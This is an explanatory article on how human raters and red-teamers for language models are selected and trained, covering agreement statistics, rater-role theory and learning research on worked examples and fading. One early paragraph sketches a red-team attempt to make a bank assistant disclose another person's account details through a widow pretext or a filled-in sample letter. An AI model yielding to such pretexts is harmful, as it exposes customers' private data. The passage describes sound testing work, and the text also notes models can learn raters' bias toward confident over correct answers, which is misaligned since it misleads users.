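# Training human raters and red-teamers: worked examples, cognitive load, accuracy and fatigue

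## Three evaluation jobs and how people are prepared for them

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to judge how the models behave. Some compare two answers and choose the better one. Some score a single answer against written criteria. Others try to make a model misbehave, so that its developers can find the fault before anyone else does. Developers use these judgments to train the models and to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

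An *evaluator* is anyone who does one of these jobs. A *rater* is an evaluator who compares or grades answers, while a red-teamer attacks the AI system. There is little direct evidence on how best to train evaluators. Psychologists have run many experiments on how novices learn from examples, mostly with school and university students, and others have trained managers to rate employees. Few researchers have tried those teaching methods on people who judge AI output. Much of the advice for evaluators is therefore inferred from studies of other learners, and it is stronger when those learners' tasks closely resemble an evaluator's.

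### Preference labeling, output grading and red-teaming

*Preference labeling* means choosing which of two or more AI outputs is better. For example, a traveler about to land at Ben Gurion Airport asks a chatbot how to reach a hotel in central Tel Aviv by public transport, and what to do with three suitcases. The rater sees two answers, one recommending the train for light luggage and the other a particular bus line, and decides which would serve the traveler better. The question comes from the dataset in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings and preferences on paired answers like these from native speakers of 47 language varieties.

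Developers mostly use preference labels to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, people rank outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, use the result to build a reward model that assigns a score to any possible output, and adjust the language model to produce more outputs that score highly. Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Either way, a few thousand human choices affect the model's answers to questions that no rater saw. If raters tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model can learn the same tendency.

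*Output grading* means scoring one output against stated criteria or a correct answer. A *rubric* is the written criteria, with a description of what earns each score. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) presents POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark built with panels of professional writers, lawyers, scientists and others. It has 66 criteria, most scored 0, 1 or 2. One criterion is depth. Suppose the model's task was to write a question about a contract. A question about when the contract takes effect earns 0 if the text states the date. A question about the total duration earns 1 if the reader has to add up several stages to answer it. A question about which of several proposed solutions would work best, and why, earns 2 because the reader has to argue for a choice.

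Developers use grades to compare models, to track whether a new version has improved, and increasingly to check automated graders. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the last use. An AI agent handles a customer's request or a data-analysis job step by step, and a second model reads the record, flags the steps it considers errors, and explains why. A person then marks each flag as "spot on", as correct about the location but poorly reasoned, or as unwarranted. The strongest AI judge matched the human annotators about 88% of the time on where the error was but only about 65% on the reasoning, so grading location alone would have made the judge look much better.

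*Red-teaming* means deliberately probing a system for harmful or unwanted behavior. For example, a red-teamer might try to make a bank's support assistant reveal details of somebody else's account. If a direct request fails, the red-teamer might claim to be the account holder's widow or ask for a sample letter with realistic details filled in, recording each attempt and the assistant's response. Developers use successful attacks to repair the system, write tests for later versions, and help decide whether to release it. The job has no answer key, and a red-teamer can be skilled at one kind of attack and still leave most possible failures unexplored. *Coverage*, the share of possible failures that an exercise has explored, therefore matters as well as the number of successes. Red-teamers also need some of a rater's preparation, because deciding whether an attack worked requires some output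 grading.

### Selection, instruction, training and monitoring

Projects often say they "trained" their evaluators, and the word can mean four different activities. *Selection* is deciding who gets the work. *Instruction* is giving people guidelines, a rubric, examples or a video. *Training with feedback* is having them attempt the task, telling them where they went wrong and why, and letting them try again. *Monitoring* is checking their work after they have started.

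Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) surveyed how researchers prepare people to label data in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, and distinguished training from instruction by whether it was interactive. They counted live sessions in which labelers could ask questions or learn why a decision did not fit the definitions. They excluded videos and detailed written schemes because the communication was one-way.

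Selection can raise a group's average accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. If five of ten candidates judge 90% of test items correctly and the other five judge 70% correctly, the average is 80%. Rejecting the weaker five raises it to 90%. Readers of a report that gives only the final figure may credit the training course for that accuracy. The same quiz can be used for selection, training or monitoring. It selects if a low score ends the application, trains if each wrong answer is followed by an explanation and another attempt, and monitors if its items appear unannounced in the ordinary workload. The quickest way to tell which use a project means is usually to check what happens after a wrong answer.

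### Accuracy and agreement

These quizzes depend on *gold items*, tasks that already have an accepted answer. A rater's accuracy is the share of gold items on which they give that answer. This measure is simple and easy to explain to raters, but for many evaluation tasks, producing the gold answers takes experts days.

Agreement between raters needs no answer key. If two people label the same items, one can count how often they match. The raw percentage is misleading, though, because people match by luck, and they do so more often when one label is much more common than the other. Statisticians therefore use *chance-corrected agreement*, of which Cohen's kappa is the best-known measure for two raters. Suppose two raters each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with these results:

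| | Second rater picks A | Second rater picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater picks A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First rater picks B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 pairs, or 80%. But each picks A 80% of the time. Two people who chose at random in those proportions would both pick A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both pick B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone would give 68% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

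κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 80% agreement here is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Had each rater picked A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.6. The table also shows that the raters often disagreed about when to choose B. Each chose it twenty times, but they both chose it in only ten cases.

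Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for larger groups, incomplete data and ordered scales such as 1 to 5. Whitehouse and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.84 for their raters, and Pisupati and colleagues report about 0.78 on the trajectories that all three of their annotators labeled, both of which are high for judgments of this kind.

Agreement statistics measure consistency between raters. Suppose two raters both take "better" to mean "more detailed", while the designers meant "more accurate", and suppose the more detailed answer is also the more accurate one in 60 of 100 pairs. The raters' agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but both are wrong on the other 40 pairs. Geiger and colleagues warn that agreement statistics do not detect a misunderstanding that every labeler shares, and that vague definitions make such misunderstandings more likely.

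How often two raters agree is only loosely connected to how accurate they are. When only one of two options is correct, one rater must be right and the other wrong whenever they disagree. The raters in the table above disagree on 20 pairs, which adds an average of 10 correct answers per rater. On the other 80 pairs they are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Even raters who agree often may therefore both be making many errors.

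### Whose standard the training should teach

All of this assumes that a right answer exists, which is debatable for questions such as whether a reply is offensive. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute, and they imply very different ideas of good training.

On the *extension* account, raters try to answer as the designers would, because the designers lack the time to judge every case themselves. Designers who disagree with a label therefore have good reason to overrule it. On the *evidence* account, raters know or can detect something that the designers do not. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. On the *authority* account, the verdict counts because of who gives it. Raters drawn at random or representatively from the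 public act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and the designers agree to be bound by the result even where they disagree with it.

Training raters toward a fixed standard suits extension almost perfectly. The job is to reproduce the designers' judgment, so any departure from it is an error, and gold items written by the designers measure the right thing. Worked examples, which show a task with its full solution and the reasoning at each step, are an obvious way to teach the standard. The same training can work for evidence about facts, but only if the gold answers are true, and designers with no medical knowledge are not qualified to write them for questions about doses. It does not work for evidence about community opinion, because teaching raters what the designers find offensive spoils any measurement of what people find offensive.

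The conflict is even sharper for authority. Coyne argues that selecting people for agreement with the designers, calibrating them through worked examples and overriding them when they deviate suppress the independence that gives them authority. High agreement is not a sign of quality here either, since members of a representative group should be expected to disagree. Representative raters can still learn how the interface works, what the question means and how their answers will affect the system without being told what to answer. In practice, though, it is hard to clarify a question without steering the reply.

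Coyne proposes breaking evaluation into separate questions and handling each according to its kind. Designers can largely decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral, but whether it should take a stance on a politically disputed matter could be treated as a question of authority. The same rater could sensibly receive thorough calibration on one question and none on another. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much the wording of instructions changes the way raters approach their work. But it could explain some of the poor agreement between raters. A rater told only to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal convictions, and different raters will choose differently.

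### What projects have actually done

That phrase comes from the instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project and forerunner of ChatGPT that is the standard historical example of screening by agreement. According to Coyne, the OpenAI researchers selected raters by comparing candidates' judgments with their own, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement, by scoring sample answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and by asking candidates how well they could recognize sensitive speech about different groups. Once the raters were at work, the researchers gave them written instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. The researchers openly aimed to align the model to their own preferences, which Coyne calls extension.

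In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set checked more closely. But they kept a channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne observes that this mixed the researchers' judgments with the workers'.

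More recent projects describe fuller programs. For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues used annotators from an outside vendor and expert annotators they hired directly. They selected the vendor's annotators through language certification and the experts through a 30-minute interview. The experts read the guidelines, then attended live sessions where the researchers explained them, and could rewatch the recordings later. The vendor gave its annotators a video walkthrough and practice quizzes. Both groups took practice tests on each of four qualities (fluency, tone, local tone and local accuracy) against answers the researchers had prepared. The pass mark was 80%, and experts who fell short repeated the training. During the work, the experts had two or three question sessions a week and the vendor's annotators had one. The team also compared the vendor's labels with the experts' gold labels to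 catch systematic errors.

The practice tests used English examples, however. A Thai or Hungarian annotator who scored 80% had understood the rubric, but might still miss a slightly wrong level of politeness in Thai or Hungarian. For that skill, the project had to rely on selection and on the later comparison with experts.

The agreement figures also don't isolate the effect of the sessions. In a pilot on local tone in five languages, Whitehouse and colleagues struggled to agree even among themselves, and 75% of paired ratings fell within one point of each other. In the full project, the figure for the same languages rose to 84%, although Italian fell from 79% to 71%. By then the team had rewritten the prompts, clarified the guidelines and built a new annotation tool, and any of these changes could account for the gain.

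POLLUX put more weight on examples. Martynov and colleagues looked for people with relevant education, professional experience and some familiarity with language models. Their expert panels then collected texts for each criterion and showed how to score them. The texts included plainly good and bad ones as well as some that were hard to score, for which the panels wrote short notes on how to reason through the case. These notes are the closest any of these programs comes to what learning researchers call a worked example.

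The experts also studied answers from 20 different models to the same prompts, because the researchers wanted annotators to recognize AI clichés before they began scoring creativity. An answer can seem creative when read alone, but reading all 20 in a row revealed the same stock material, such as rain outside the window and whitened knuckles whenever a couple quarreled.

Candidates then took an exam in which they had to reach a matching coefficient of 0.7 with reference answers. When a score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's written comment to judge how serious the difference was, which is sensible when the reference is itself a judgment. The pass marks of 75%, 80% and 0.7 in these three projects aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how they count a match. Any such threshold is a convention until someone compares the later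 work of people who scored above and below it.

Few projects state what preparation costs. An exception is a benchmark by Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, which examines whether chatbots that offer emotional support encourage people to stop thinking problems through for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a manual with 20 attributes, and seven graduate trainees in clinical psychology learned to apply it. The trainees studied the manual, coded a calibration set independently, met in a workshop to work through their disagreements and then coded a second set. The team recorded the hours and the money:

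| Phase | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 |
| Reviewer onboarding and workshops | 15 | $1,500 |
| Main annotation | 163 | $6,528 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 |

Preparation took a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money, and most of that went into deciding on the standard to be taught. The shares would shrink in a larger project, because a manual takes the same time and money to produce however many items people judge. For comparison, POLLUX spent 24,447 hours and about $262,000 on its main annotation alone.

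After calibration, Badawi and colleagues excluded one of the seven trainees for quality reasons. The remaining six matched the experts' gold answers 78.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65 to 0.67. All seven had attended the workshop, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The workshop may well have helped, but the final figures also reflect the exclusion and the practice everyone gained in the first round.

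These projects are probably better documented than most. Geiger and colleagues examined 164 papers on machine learning with Twitter data and found 74 that used new labels from people. Only 11 of the 74, about 15%, described any interactive training, while 32 included formal definitions or examples. The labelers were mostly sorting tweets, not judging AI output. The 15% reflects only what was reported, and the projects behind the other 63 papers may have trained people without mentioning it. Geiger and colleagues were not greatly troubled by the figure, since many labeling tasks need no special training. But when a paper doesn't mention training, a reader deciding whether to trust its labels can't tell whether there was any. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) later extended the inquiry to papers from the life sciences, physical sciences, social sciences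 and humanities.

The 2020 survey was also a labeling project, with students as the labelers. Geiger and colleagues set aside the first two weeks for training on papers that they did not include in the results, and the team met weekly to discuss disagreements. In the first round, all labelers gave the same answer on 66.67% of questions on average. In the second, after the team had revised its definitions, the figure was 84.80%. Some of this rise would have appeared even if nobody's judgment had improved, because two people agree unanimously more often than five do. Five students labeled each paper in the first round, while the second required as few as two people, who had a summary of the earlier labels in front of them.

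## How cognitive load theory explains worked examples and fading

POLLUX's expert panels showed annotators how to reason through hard cases, while the MENLO team relied more on guidelines, live sessions and quizzes. Cognitive load theory is the main reason to expect beginners to learn more from the panels' approach. John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed the theory in the 1980s. *Cognitive load* is the demand a task places on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Sweller and his colleagues mostly tested the theory on students learning subjects like algebra, geometry and programming. They did not study people judging AI output, so applying the theory to evaluators is always an inference.

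### Solving a problem without learning from it

In *Story of a Research Program*, Sweller traces cognitive load theory to an experiment with number puzzles. Undergraduates had two possible moves, and Sweller had chosen the numbers so that only alternating between them would work. The students solved the puzzles easily, with very few failures, but hardly any noticed the alternating pattern. A new rater taking a practice quiz could similarly try scores until the software accepts one, and learn nothing that would help with the next item.

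Working memory can handle only a few separate items at a time, whereas long-term memory is vast. *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (Sweller, 1994) argues that learning overcomes this limit by building *schemas*, organized pieces of knowledge in long-term memory that working memory can treat as a single item. Chess experts can reproduce a position after a brief look because they see a familiar configuration rather than two dozen separate pieces, as a novice would. With enough practice, a schema also becomes automatic. A fluent reader recognizes a word without thinking about its letters, which frees attention for the meaning of the sentence.

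Someone without the right schema has to search for a solution. A geometry student asked to find angle X in a diagram might notice that X equals a second angle, make that angle a subgoal, and look for a theorem that gives it. The student must remember the goal, the subgoal and the known angles throughout. This search is an efficient way to find X, but Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, argued that it has too little in common with acquiring a schema and uses up the capacity that learning needs. To build a schema, the student has to notice what kind of problem this is and which move suits it. Students learned more when teachers asked them to find as many angles as they could, because they had no particular goal to work back from.

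A *worked example* removes the search. One of Sweller's solves an equation for *a*:

(a + b)/c = d

a + b = dc

a = dc − b

A student reading a worked example needs to attend only to each line and the rule that leads to the next, which is close to what the schema will contain. Sweller and Cooper tested worked examples in four algebra experiments published in 1985. Students got through the examples much faster than they could solve equivalent problems, and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had practised by solving problems. According to Matuschak's reading notes on the paper, in one experiment that controlled for study time, they took about half as long on the later problems and made a fifth as many errors.

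The gains held only for problems with the same structure as the examples. This is a serious limit for evaluators, who rarely see the same fault twice in the same form. A rater who has studied an invented opening time may not recognize an invented legal right as the same mistake. Varied examples are the obvious remedy, but variety also adds load. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) describes a geometry study in which variety was expected to help students who studied worked examples and hurt those who solved problems unaided. The results fitted that pattern.

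### Element interactivity in a grading task

Some material is hard because there is a lot of it, and some because a learner has to grasp several things together. Sweller calls the second property *element interactivity*. Foreign nouns have very little of it, since a student can learn each one separately. Turning a/b = c into a = cb has more, and Sweller counts five elements in it: multiply the left side by b; do the same to the right side; write the new equation, ab/b = cb; cancel the b's on the left; and arrive at a = cb. Each is simple, but none makes much sense without the others. Someone fluent in algebra treats all five as a single element.

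A short grading task can be just as dense. Suppose a swimming club posts this notice: "The pool will close on 3 March while we repair the heating. We expect to reopen on 17 March. Members may swim free at Northside during the closure." A member gives the notice to a chatbot and asks why the pool is closing and whether the club will extend memberships. The chatbot's answer is:

> The pool is closing on 3 March so that staff can repair the heating. The closure should last two weeks, and the club will automatically extend your membership by the same amount. In the meantime, you can swim free at Northside.

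The rater has a rubric with three criteria:

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Responds to every part of the question | Responds to some parts | Responds to none |
| Support | The notice supports every claim | A minor detail lacks support | A claim the member might act on lacks support |
| Clarity | Clear on first reading | Needs a second reading | Still unclear after that |

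The promise of an extension is fluent and considerate but unsupported. By a count like Sweller's, a novice must consider about five elements together to score Support: the answer promises an extension, the notice doesn't mention one, silence counts as lack of support however plausible the claim, a member might act on the promise, and the score is therefore 0 rather than 1. Learning which key submits the score involves only one element.

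*Intrinsic load* comes from this interactivity, so it depends on both the task and the learner's knowledge. *Extraneous load* comes from how the instructor presents the material and what the learner has to do with it. A novice struggles when the two together exceed working memory. Sweller therefore reasoned that poor presentation matters most when the material is dense and may do no harm when it is easy.

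In 1994 Sweller also held that instructors could not change intrinsic load. De Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, pointed out that other researchers, including some of Sweller's collaborators, were reducing it by starting with simpler versions of a task. Under the 2019 restatement, instructors can change intrinsic load by changing what people have to learn or by making them more expert. In one experiment, learners who saw the elements separately and then together did better than learners who saw the full material twice. For the pool item, trainees could spend an hour matching single claims to single notices before they see the other two criteria.

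### The same item with more and less help

As a worked example, the pool item could come with this explanation from an expert:

> Completeness is 2 because the answer responds to both of the member's questions. Whether the second response is true is judged under Support. Support is 0. The closing date, the reason and the free swimming are all in the notice, and the two weeks follow from its dates, but the notice doesn't mention extending memberships. "Because the closure should last two weeks" only explains why an extension would be fair, and the club may be offering Northside instead. This is more than a minor error because a member who believed it might not ask for a refund. Clarity is 2 because the whole answer is easy to follow, including the unsupported promise, which has already been marked down under Support.

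A *completion problem* leaves some of the steps to the rater:

> Completeness: 2. The answer responds to both parts of the question.
>
> Support: The closing date, the reason and the free swimming are in the notice, and the two weeks follow from the dates. Which claim is left? What in the notice supports it? What might a member who believed it do? What score would you give?
>
> Clarity: 2. The answer is easy to follow.

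The independent task contains the notice, the question, the answer and the rubric, with one instruction:

> Score the answer on each criterion and give a reason for each score.

In practice a trainer would use a different item for each form, so that nobody could answer from memory, and would give feedback after the second and third forms.

People skim full examples. Completion problems address this because, as Sweller and colleagues explain, a learner has to understand the given part of a solution to finish it. Asking the learner to explain each step of a full example also prevents skimming, but it can overload a beginner. *Fading* means starting with almost complete solutions and removing steps until the learner does everything. Van Merriënboer used this sequence to teach programming, giving students unfinished programs with more and more left to write.

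A bare gold label for the same item would be "2, 0, 2". A rater who had given Support a 2 would learn that this was wrong, but could easily misread why. They might think the answer lost its points for working out the two weeks, or for mentioning Northside, which the member hadn't asked about. A rater who blamed the mention of Northside would go on to mark down other answers for harmless extra facts, and might not discover the mistake until the next gold item. The expert's explanation rules out both guesses. It also shows how to separate 0 from 1, and why a false promise doesn't reduce the score for Completeness. Sweller and colleagues draw a similar distinction between examples that give only a solution and examples that show how someone reached it.

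The pool item suits the theory unusually well because the notice determines what counts as support. Algebra is even more definite, since anyone can check each line against a rule. Many ratings have no steps that can be checked this way. Two experts choosing the warmer of two condolence messages may agree on the choice but give different reasons, and their written reasons may not be what decided it. De Jong notes that conflicting information and uncertain relations make material harder regardless of how many elements it has, and a rater judging warmth faces plenty of both.

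The theorists reply that complex skills have routine parts and parts that need judgment, which they teach differently. For the routine parts, Sweller and colleagues recommend giving step-by-step instructions when the learner needs them. For judgment, they recommend first explaining how the subject is organized and how to approach its problems, then giving varied tasks with gradually less help. Sweller and a co-author have also tried worked examples on an ill-defined task, recognizing designers' styles. The reply is fair but limited. Matching claims to sources is a routine that most graders could learn from examples, even when the overall grade is a matter of judgment. For the condolence messages, an example would mainly teach the taste of the training's designers, which is useful only if they want raters to reproduce it.

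Sweller and colleagues are more pessimistic about general thinking skills. They argue that people acquire these skills without being taught, and that about a century of attempts to teach them has produced little evidence of improvement in unrelated subjects. If they are right, a course telling raters to "think critically" would achieve very little. But they also report that pointing out when a general skill applies can help. For example, most adults already know how to check a promise against a notice, but some need to learn to do so when the promise is confident and well explained.

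### Where to put the rubric

If the rubric is in a separate document, the rater has to remember the promise of an extension while looking up the difference between 0 and 1, then remember the rubric's wording while returning to the answer. Sweller calls this problem *split attention*. It arises when someone must combine two sources that make little sense apart, such as a geometry diagram and the solution printed beneath it. In experiments on several subjects, students learned faster and scored higher when the solution steps were inside the diagram. The equivalent for grading would be to put the Support descriptions next to the Support score, on the same screen as the notice and the answer.

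The remedy for *redundancy* is to remove one source instead of integrating the two. Chandler and Sweller gave students a labeled diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs, with sentences describing the same flow. The diagram was clear by itself, and students learned more without the sentences, which took effort to read and added nothing. Rater guidelines often have the same problem, with two pages of prose restating a rubric table. Moving the prose closer to the table would only make it harder to ignore. A designer can check for redundancy by covering one source. If the other still makes complete sense, the covered one may be unnecessary.

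Both remedies have limits. De Jong warns that integrating everything can make a page unreadable, and a rubric as long as POLLUX's, which has 66 criteria, would make the answer hard to find. De Jong also cites a study in which repeated information helped learners because it was short and close to what it described. So a two-word reminder beside each score may be worth keeping even though the full rubric is a click away.

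Spoken explanations cause a related difficulty, because a sentence in a video disappears before a learner has finished processing it. Sweller and colleagues report that learners do better when they can control the pace. Long spoken passages can also work less well than text. A video walkthrough is probably fine for showing raters where the buttons are, but they need a written explanation they can reread for an argument about the difference between 0 and 1.

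### When the example becomes redundant

After enough practice, a rater may recognize "a plausible promise that isn't in the source" at a glance. The expert's explanation of the pool item is then redundant, like the sentences about blood flow, but the rater still has to read it and compare it with a schema they already have. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed studies in which methods that worked very well for inexperienced learners became useless, or even harmful, for experienced ones. This is the case for fading, which gives novices the steps they need and removes them as raters acquire the schema and need to practice without them.

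The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines expertise narrowly, as knowledge of the specific task, which does not require professional standing. A lawyer who has never used a rubric may need examples of scoring but no help with contracts, while a rater with three years' experience may need examples again when the rubric changes. Job titles and length of service are therefore poor guides to who should skip the examples, and performance on a few unaided items would be a better one.

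Even beginners can learn simple material better by answering questions than by studying worked examples. Sweller and colleagues describe experiments in which students learned to solve complex mathematical problems better from worked examples, but learned definitions better when they had to produce the answers themselves. A project that uses 20 error tags with fixed meanings should probably quiz people on them and save the worked examples for judgments like Support.

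Motivation could also explain expertise reversal. An experienced rater given an explanation of the obvious may get bored and skim the rest of the course, including the parts that are new. This would lower test scores just as overloaded working memory would. Measuring effort might separate the two explanations, since a bored learner should try much less hard than an overloaded one. Cognitive load theorists already have a measure of this kind, called task involvement. It combines performance with the mental effort that learners report, so its accuracy depends on those reports.

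De Jong has strong doubts about measures of cognitive load. Researchers usually ask a single question about mental effort, but they have used scales of 5, 7, 9, 10 and 100 points, and some ask about difficulty instead. Ratings can't be compared across studies. The best-performing group in one experiment reported a load of about 3 out of 7, while the worst-performing group in another reported 2.5. De Jong also lists 14 studies in which teaching methods led to different performance but not to different ratings of load. One is the 1992 study by Fred Paas that introduced the mental effort scale. Sweller had cited it as direct evidence that worked examples help by reducing load, yet students' effort ratings during learning were the same in every condition. In many other experiments, researchers did not measure load at all but inferred it from the test scores it was supposed to explain.

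Sweller and colleagues reply that comparisons have found the rating scale as valid and reliable as physiological measures, and that it is easier to use and detects small differences. They accept that one overall rating can't easily separate intrinsic from extraneous load, and describe a ten-item questionnaire designed to separate them as promising but in need of more evidence. They also leave open how age, gender and time on the task affect the ratings. Their case for the scale as a rough measure of effort is reasonable, but they offer much less support for the claim that extraneous load is what holds learners back in any particular experiment.

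The explanation is therefore weaker than the teaching results, which are based on how well people performed afterward. This makes little difference for fading, because boredom and overload are both reasons to stop showing examples to people who no longer need them. The cause would matter to a project that made everyone read the examples and paid a bonus for reading them closely. The bonus might reduce boredom, but if redundant text is taking up working memory, closer reading would make the problem worse.

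## What learning experiments found about examples, fading and prior knowledge

Experiments can show when worked examples help, and how much, even if nobody is sure why. Almost all the relevant experiments used school or university students, mostly in mathematics and science, and none tested people who judge AI output.

### Examples, practice and missing steps

In Sweller and Cooper's classic algebra experiments, the example groups usually studied an example and then solved a similar problem, while the comparison groups only solved problems (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000, *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*). The experiments therefore showed the value of combining examples with practice, but did not test examples alone.

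The order of examples and practice problems matters too. In 1993 Trafton and Reiser gave two groups the same six examples and six practice problems. One group solved each problem straight after the matching example, and the other read all six examples before solving anything. On a later test, the students who had alternated took less time and gave more accurate solutions. Rater training often resembles the less effective order, with a guidelines session or video first and a quiz at the end.

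Renkl and colleagues thought that even alternating pairs asked too much too soon, because a student had to go from reading one complete solution to producing the next. They compared pairs with fading in two ninth-grade classes at a German *Hauptschule*, the lowest of the country's three school tracks. One problem asked for the monthly bill of a furnace that runs nonstop at 1,000 volts and 20 amps, when a kilowatt-hour costs 0.22 marks. The solution has three steps:

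1,000 × 20 = 20,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts

20 × 24 × 30 = 14,400 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month

14,400 × 0.22 = 3,168 marks

The 20 students in the fading class saw a complete example, then a problem with the last step missing, then one with the last two missing, and finally one with no steps given. The 15 students in the other class saw an example, a whole problem, another example and another problem. Students in both classes had six steps to read and six to solve. The same teacher taught both 45-minute lessons, and the students took a test two days later.

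That experiment had obvious weaknesses. The teacher was one of the researchers and knew what they hoped to find, and the researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random. They then ran a laboratory version with 54 psychology students in Mississippi, assigned at random, who learned probability from a computer program. This time fading removed the first step first. The average test scores, as percentages of the available points, were:

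| | Fading | Example–problem pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom, near transfer | 79 | 62 |
| Classroom, far transfer | 36 | 21 |
| Laboratory, near transfer | 54 | 44 |
| Laboratory, far transfer | 39 | 43 |

*Near transfer* means solving a problem with the same structure as the examples but a different story. One training problem asked for the chance that a photograph was neither blurred nor too dark, and a near-transfer question asked for the chance that a bread roll was neither unsalted nor burned. *Far transfer* requires a change of method, and one question asked for the chance that a driver would meet a green light in the morning but have to stop in the evening. Only the near-transfer differences were statistically significant. In *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003), Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill later described fading's near-transfer advantage over pairs as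 reliable.

Renkl and colleagues attributed the fading group's advantage to fewer errors in practice. In the laboratory, the fading group solved 66% of the missing steps correctly and the other group 52%, and the gap in near transfer almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for this difference. The explanation is plausible, but the groups practised different mixes of steps. Students in the fading group attempted the first step of a problem three times as often as the last, while the other group attempted each step equally often. If first steps were easier, the fading group would have made fewer errors even without learning more. The test results don't depend on this explanation, because everyone took the same test.

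### Letting the learner's answers set the pace

A fixed schedule removes the next step whether or not the learner has understood the last one. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared such a schedule with an adaptive one. They taught 65 first-year students at a Phoenix high school, who knew nothing about the subject, to find the total resistance of a parallel circuit. For a 16-ohm and an 8-ohm speaker on a 6-volt battery, a student first works out the current through each speaker (0.375 and 0.75 amps), then adds the currents to get 1.125 amps, and finally divides 6 volts by that total to get about 5.3 ohms.

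The fixed schedule had eight problems: two fully worked, two with the last step missing, two with the last two steps missing, and two with no help. On the adaptive schedule, a student who solved all the missing steps in one problem had to solve one more step in the next. If the student got a step wrong, the next problem showed that step and any earlier ones already worked out.

On problems like those in the lesson, the adaptive group averaged 95 and the fixed group 87. The adaptive group also practiced for about two minutes less. The gain came from students with lower grades, who averaged 95 with adaptive fading and 77 with the fixed schedule. Students with higher grades did about equally well either way, perhaps because they were already close to the maximum. On problems with a new structure, the adaptive group averaged 20 and the fixed group 7, so even the adaptive group failed most of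 the questions.

The adaptive schedule could also withdraw help faster. A student who made no mistakes was working unaided by the fourth problem, compared with the seventh on the fixed schedule. A faster fixed schedule might have worked just as well for strong students. Speed less convincingly explains the gains of weaker students, who were more likely to need a step shown again.

Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008), in *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, tested examples against a stronger alternative, the Cognitive Tutor, a geometry program that marks every step and offers hints on request. One group used the program alone. Two other groups used it with examples added, which faded on a fixed schedule for one group and an adaptive schedule for the other. All the students had to name the theorem behind each step, and the program used their answers to estimate the probability that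 each student understood each theorem. In the adaptive version, it stopped showing worked steps for a theorem once the estimate reached 0.7, and showed them again if the estimate fell below 0.5.

In a laboratory study with 57 German students, the group given adaptive fading averaged 0.52 on the test, while the other two groups, given fixed fading or the tutor alone, averaged 0.41. A week later the averages were 0.49 and 0.38. Fixed fading was no better than the tutor alone. A three-week classroom study near Pittsburgh had less clear results. It started with 51 students, but only 20 took all three tests. The groups did not differ at the end of the course. Three weeks later the adaptive group did better than the students who had used the tutor alone, but not significantly better than those given fixed fading.

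In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues also added faded examples to the Cognitive Tutor. In their first experiment, students who had examples acquired comparable procedural skills in less time than students who didn't. Examples therefore seem to help most when the alternative is practice with little help. A project whose practice quiz already explains every mistake will probably gain less accuracy from worked examples than the classic experiments suggest, although it may save some training time.

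### The average effect, and the trouble with asking for explanations

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effects from 55 studies, with students from elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48. Hedges' g, like d, is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, but with a correction for small samples. If test scores follow a bell curve, this means the average student who studied examples did better than about 68% of those who didn't. Examples had a medium effect both for learning something new and for practicing it later.

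An average like this is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular course. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, an earlier version of the analysis, Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues reported 185 effects ranging from −1.80 to 4.66, of which 41 were negative. They estimated that about 94% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. Only four of their 40 articles involved fading, so the average mostly concerns examples in general.

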